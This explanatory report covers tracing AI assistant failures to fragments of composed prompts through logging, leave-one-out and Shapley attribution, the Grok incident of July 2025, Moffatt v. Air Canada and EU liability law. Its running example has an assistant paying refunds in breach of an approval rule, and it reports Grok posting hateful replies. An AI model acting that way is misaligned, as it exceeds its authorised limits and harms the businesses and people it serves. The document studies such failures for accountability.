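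The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software logs each tool call on its own line and never changes that line afterwards. The paper also cites a survey that found no shared standard for what to record about an agent's run, so a vendor and a payment company may keep incompatible logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that model developers keep structured records that downstream companies can refer to in their own.

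Composed prompts exist only in deployment, which may be the stage with the least logging. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) reports research on machine-learning projects in which the training code had the most logging statements and the deployment code had the fewest. Logging also calls for restraint, because a full record of the kettle request contains the customer's name and order, and the vendor has to limit who can read it and for how long.

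### Replaying the request without one fragment

A provenance record shows what was in the prompt, but not what made a difference. To find that out, an investigator can remove one fragment and replay the request, as a vendor would in testing. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, call this leave-one-out attribution. If φ is the outcome the investigator measures, the effect of a fragment is:

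effect = φ(full prompt) − φ(prompt without the fragment)

Here φ could be the share of runs in which the assistant pays, or the log probability that the model produces the recorded reply.

For the shop's four fragments, this takes five versions of the prompt, or 150 runs at 30 runs each. A vendor with a few dozen fragments can still do all the replays, but the number of runs grows large when the parts are single words in a long prompt, because each part needs its own replay. Liaw and colleagues present an algorithm whose number of model evaluations depends on the error the user will accept and not on the length of the prompt. It works if the joint effects of groups of words shrink quickly enough as the groups get larger. Their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this. The algorithm also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which vendors rarely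 have for a commercial model. Faster methods exist, but Liaw and colleagues warn that these offer no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the prompt interact, as conflicting instructions do.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) has a small example of such a replay. The prompt contained a puzzle's size and the workers' speeds, a requirement to convert the answer's units, and an instruction to report a value smaller than the calculated one. With the full prompt, the model answered 1 in all five samples.

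| Part removed | Answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and workers' speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Unit conversion | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to report a smaller value | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The calculation requires the size and the speeds, yet removing them changed only one answer. The model guessed a small number of hours, usually 1, so the low score reflects a coincidence.

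The same could happen with a refund. If the assistant learned in training that shops usually give money back within a few days, it might still issue the refund after the investigator deletes the engineer's line. The line would then seem to have had no effect, even though the model may have followed it the first time. Common checks on attribution methods don't rule this out. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these checks as testing whether removing the top-ranked parts makes the original reply much less likely and whether the scores predict the effects of other removals.

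A replay of a long conversation can also mislead if it keeps earlier replies that the deleted fragment influenced. Suppose the assistant wrote "I'll arrange your refund" in its second message and paid in its fourth. If the investigator deletes the engineer's line and replays only the fourth message, the promise remains and may lead the assistant to pay. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes a similar point about single replies, where methods that ignore influence passing through the model's own earlier words attribute the reply to the wrong parts of the prompt. The replay should therefore start where the fragment first entered the conversation.

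### Where removal misleads

In the day-10 case, removing either line ends the violation. Without the engineer's line, the assistant asks a supervisor. Without the approval rule, it still pays but breaks no rule. Each line therefore has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2 for a single violation. An investigator who tried only one removal would think that line was the whole cause.

Repetition causes the opposite error. Suppose the command to pay also appears in the shop's onboarding guide. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each gets an effect of 0, even though the assistant would not have paid if both were removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of agents, where a duplicate agent compensates for the one the researcher removes.

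Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score that measures only what a part adds to the rest of the prompt, so that repetition doesn't make an instruction look more important. In one of their examples, a person asks the way to a café, hears "turn left" from two people and "turn right" from a third, and turns left. They say the first adviser should get most of the credit. But their formula gives each of two exact duplicates a score of zero, and by the same logic it would give both advisers almost nothing, because either one's advice was enough. That may be acceptable for shortening a prompt, but it would hide the instruction an investigator is looking for.

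Removing all copies of an instruction together, as is done in testing, works only if the investigator recognizes them as copies. That is harder when two authors have worded them differently.

### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, avoids counting one violation twice. To compute it, we start with an empty prompt, add the fragments one at a time and record how much each one changes the outcome. We repeat this for every possible order of adding the fragments and average each fragment's changes. Each fragment keeps its usual place in the prompt, regardless of when it is added.

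| Order of adding | Change when the approval rule is added | Change when the engineer's line is added |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule, then engineer's line | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer's line, then approval rule | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

For *n* fragments, let v(S) be the outcome when the prompt contains only the set of fragments S. The share of fragment *i* is the sum, over every set S that leaves it out, of:

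[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of fragments in the set, and the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly those fragments come before *i*. The shares always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

*TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs back to passages in long prompts, distinguishes two patterns. In a unanimity game, the output appears only if every text in a particular group is present, as with the approval rule and the engineer's line. In an existence game, any one text in the group is enough, as with the two copies of the command to pay. Every text in the group has a share above zero in both patterns, whereas leave-one-out would miss the duplicates.

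The result still depends on what the investigator measures. Suppose the assistant leaves payments to staff unless the engineer's line is present. With that line alone, it pays every unapproved request, and with the approval rule as well, it pays 60%. These figures are invented. The shares, in percentage points, are:

| Outcome measured | Approval rule | Engineer's line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
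| Payments that break the approval rule | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| All payments without approval | −20 | 80 | 60 |

The first row assigns the approval rule half the effect because without the rule there is nothing to violate. In the second row, the rule's share is negative because it prevents some payments. A shop that wants fewer unapproved refunds should use the second row, because the first might lead it to delete the rule, which would end the violations but increase the payments.

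Repeating the command also shifts the shares. If the command appears twice and the assistant always breaks the rule, the approval rule's share rises from ½ to ⅔, and each copy of the command gets ⅙. The product team would appear more responsible because somebody else repeated the command.

An alternative, the Banzhaf value, gives every combination of the other fragments the same weight. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) calculates it for prompts with four fields, and notes that Banzhaf shares don't generally add up to the total effect. In the example with two copies, they would be ¾, ¼ and ¼, which add up to 1¼. This makes them awkward for dividing responsibility for one violation.

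Both methods require running every combination of fragments. Four fragments have 16 combinations and 20 have 1,048,576, so an investigator with many fragments has to sample combinations or group fragments. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five instruction components for agents and found that the components interfere with one another. The pattern of interference reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so the vendor would have to repeat the analysis after changing models.

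Some combinations are impossible, such as a prompt with both version 2 and version 3 of the returns policy. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adjusts the Shapley formula to average only over prompts that could exist. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the Shapley value's mathematical guarantees can fail when a model samples its replies at random, so the investigator should compare rates over repeated replays rather than single replays.

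### Equal shares, unequal fault

The half-and-half result means that the violation needed both lines. It isn't evidence that either author did anything wrong, because the formula uses only which fragments were present and what the model did. The shares would be the same whether the engineer knew about the approval rule and ignored it or had never heard of it.

The calculation also leaves out whatever wasn't in the prompt. A check in the payment system would have stopped the refund, but a missing check isn't a fragment, so it gets no share. The code that joined the two lines and the test that nobody ran get no share either. These are often the best candidates for fault, since the approval rule was sensible and the engineer's line would have been harmless in an application without such a rule.

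### Grok in July 2025

In a well-documented case, xAI traced output from its Grok chatbot to lines in a prompt. On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the company had changed code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which unexpectedly added deprecated instructions to the bot's prompt.

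A copy of the full statement on the web page *groks instructies* lists 11 added instructions, most of them harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI removed instructions experimentally and identified three lines as the cause. One said that the bot was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to be engaging, and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread.

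Reflecting the tone of a friendly post is an ordinary request, and whoever wrote the line may not have foreseen that it would conflict with the chatbot's other values when a post was hateful. xAI didn't publish how many runs it made or which combinations it tried, so outsiders can't tell whether all three lines were needed or one would have been enough.

The three lines were only part of the cause. Someone at xAI had apparently withdrawn these instructions, and the code put them back. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists system prompts and the code that joins an agent's inputs as separate sources of incidents, and this incident involved both. An inquiry that examined only the three lines would blame their author for text that was no longer supposed to be in use.

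xAI's statement describes end-to-end tests of the bot before release, including its system prompt. They didn't prevent this change from staying live for 16 hours. Afterwards, xAI deleted the added instructions, replayed simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong, and introduced new monitoring and release procedures. The statement also stresses that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Since xAI makes both the model and the bot, that distinction doesn't move responsibility to another company, but it could if the bot had belonged to a customer.

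xAI's published prompts could not replace a provenance record. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in the history of those prompts, which xAI updated by hand. He suggests publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. That would still miss text that other code adds later, unless the published version is the finished prompt.

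### Who had a duty to prevent it

Three criteria help decide who should have prevented a bad output: control over the part that went wrong, knowledge of the risk, and the ability to test for it. It would be unfair to hold someone to a duty they could not carry out. The table applies the criteria to the support assistant.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Ability to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model handles conflicts in general | Doesn't know the shop's rules | Invented conflicts only |
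| Application developer (the vendor) | Template, joining code, access to tools | Can read every fragment but may not know what the shop wants | The whole prompt |
| Tenant (the support manager) | The shop's settings | Knows what the shop wants but can't see the template | Whatever the vendor's tools allow |
| Policy owner (the legal department) | The policy's text, dates and scope | Knows the rule but perhaps not that a model uses it | Usually none |
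| Tool author (the payment engineer) | The tool's description and code | Knows what a call does but perhaps not who may approve it | The tool on its own |

**The model developer** is the only party that can change the model, and can improve every application at once, for example by training the model to follow stated priorities and to report a conflict instead of hiding it. But nobody can train a model to choose the right refund window when the shop hasn't chosen one. The developer's duty is better limited to the model's general behavior and to telling customers how often the model ignores a priority rule. A vendor that knows a rule fails in one case out of five can add a check to the payment system.

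**The application developer** has the strongest duty, because it alone controls how the fragments are combined and can test the result. In the day-10 case, the vendor could have read both lines, run one unapproved request and noticed the payment. A vendor with thousands of tenants can't read settings that change every hour, and it has no say over a shop's returns policy, but it can detect that a prompt contains both 14 and 30 days without choosing between them. It can run automatic tests whenever someone saves a setting, show the shop any conflict and hold payments until the shop decides. If tenants can write more text than anyone could check, the vendor can still limit what the assistant is able to do.

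**The tenant**, here the shop, knows what it wants and gains from the assistant's work, so it makes sense for the shop to decide which window applies. On day 20, two people at the shop have given different answers, and no outside company can settle that for them. The shop has a much weaker duty to find conflicts with text it can't see. Fin can reasonably leave staff to check their own guidance and procedures, but a vendor can't expect them to check a hidden template. If the vendor shows the shop the finished prompt and lets it run test requests, the shop can fairly take on more of the duty.

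**The policy owner** should state when a policy starts and what it covers, and withdraw it when it ends. If nobody has told the legal department that an assistant applies its documents, it could fairly say that it wrote the policy for people, who would have phoned to ask about the 30-day setting. Whoever connects the folder should tell the department about the assistant. Once the department knows, it can foresee that an undated policy will lead to wrong refunds.

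**The tool author** knows best what a call to the tool does. An engineer who writes that issue_refund needs approval, when the code pays immediately, creates a danger that the others can't see from the prompt. But a payment company whose tool serves hundreds of applications can't know each one's approval rules, and its tool is supposed to pay when called. In that case, the vendor should add an approval check between the model and the tool.

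If five parties divide the duty, each may assume that another has done the work. Naming the vendor as the party that must check the finished prompt avoids this, and the others remain responsible for the accuracy of their own fragments. The vendor can hand the check to the shop by contract, but the shop can do it only if it gets the finished prompt and a way to test it.

### What *Prompt Governance?* concludes

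Governments have begun to regulate system prompts, partly because officials can read them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), presented at the FAccT conference in June, reviews 287 research papers and eight policy documents on system prompts. The research contains contradictory claims about whether system prompts make models safer, more accurate or more consistent. The policies tend to rest on two assumptions, that reading an instruction reveals what its author intended and that it lets the reader predict what the model will do. Neumann and her co-authors conclude that neither assumption reliably holds, and that rules built on them risk creating a "false sense of control".

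They also discuss prompts with several authors. When a model provider, an application developer and a customer each add instructions, it becomes harder to tell who is accountable, whose text a company must disclose and who can change it. An inspector who reads only one system prompt may therefore be examining the wrong thing. A US government memorandum on buying AI systems recognizes that several companies can add layers of instructions, but it leaves system prompts out of its section on evaluating models.

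The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the rules for model providers, goes further in asking providers of the most advanced models to give evaluators a specification of the model's intended behavior, including its system prompt. But as Neumann and colleagues point out, the code doesn't deal with layers added by other companies. It requires no version history or change log for prompts, and no new evaluation when a prompt changes, so a provider could disclose a prompt and replace it the next day.

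The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires model providers to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four internal roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A vendor could similarly name an owner for each fragment and another for the finished prompt, but the code doesn't require this.

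*Prompt Governance?* recommends recording and justifying each change to a prompt, evaluating how instructions from different parties interact, and setting clear thresholds that a system must meet before release. It reviews claims and contains no new experiments, but the experiments on conflicting instructions support its main point. Two people can agree on what a composed prompt says and still be wrong about which instruction the model will follow. The paper doesn't cover how to divide responsibility when the parties' instructions conflict.

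### A chatbot and a web page that disagreed

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known legal decision on contradictory company information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the lower fare within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

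The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five requirements:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the customer reasonably relied on it
- the customer suffered a loss as a result

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this, holding the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada couldn't explain why customers should trust its web page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

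The tribunal held Air Canada liable without finding out why its chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody knows whether it used a language model or whether its instructions contained both rules. A company can therefore be liable to a customer even when no one has identified the fragment at fault.

The airline still weakened its case by not submitting evidence. It relied on terms in its contract but didn't submit them, so that defense failed. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A vendor in a dispute with a shop might have the same problem if it couldn't show which refund setting was in the prompt.

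The decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analyzes the problem only superficially. It covers the company's liability to its customer, but not how the company might recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

It also wouldn't help every customer. Suppose the assistant promises a refund on day 20 and the shop refuses under the 14-day policy. The customer had already bought the kettle, so the promise didn't cause the purchase. On the tribunal's reasoning, the customer would need some other loss, such as the cost of posting the kettle back. A customer who asked about returns before buying would have a much better claim.

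### What EU law covers

The EU AI Act assigns duties to a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and to its deployer, which uses it in its own work. The support vendor would normally be the provider of the assistant, and the shop would be a deployer. The strictest duties apply only to high-risk uses, and refunding a shop's customers isn't one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding on loans.

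An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, also delayed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for systems built into other products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's member governments.

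Once they do, a composed prompt that sorts job applications will need good records, because the Act requires documentation and logging for high-risk systems. But the Act assigns duties to the provider and the deployer of the whole system, and it gives no separate role to the employees who wrote the fragments. It also doesn't settle whether the vendor or the employer should have noticed if the vendor's template contradicts the employer's hiring policy.

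The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation for damage caused by defective products. It replaces rules from 1985, and the EU corrected its text in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news notice, adds that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers.

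ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive will make companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people, even if the companies were not at fault, but not for lost money. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes customers bear any losses its AI agent causes. A wrongly refused refund is lost money, so the directive wouldn't help the customer with the kettle. It could apply if the assistant combined an old cleaning guide with a new safety notice and gave advice that injured someone.

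Even then, composed prompts raise questions that no court has had to answer under the directive. A support manager who types a plain-language setting may or may not count as a developer of software. The date rule suits a product that a company releases once, but an assistant that went on sale in 2025 may have an almost entirely different prompt by 2027.

A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have clarified some of this, but the EU withdrew it. In the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same month, reports that members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to bring such rules back.

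For now, the vendor and the shop have to settle much of this in their contract. It could state who approves each fragment, who tests the finished prompt after a change, how long the vendor keeps provenance records and who pays for a wrong refund. The contract would bind only the vendor and the shop, not the customer with the kettle.
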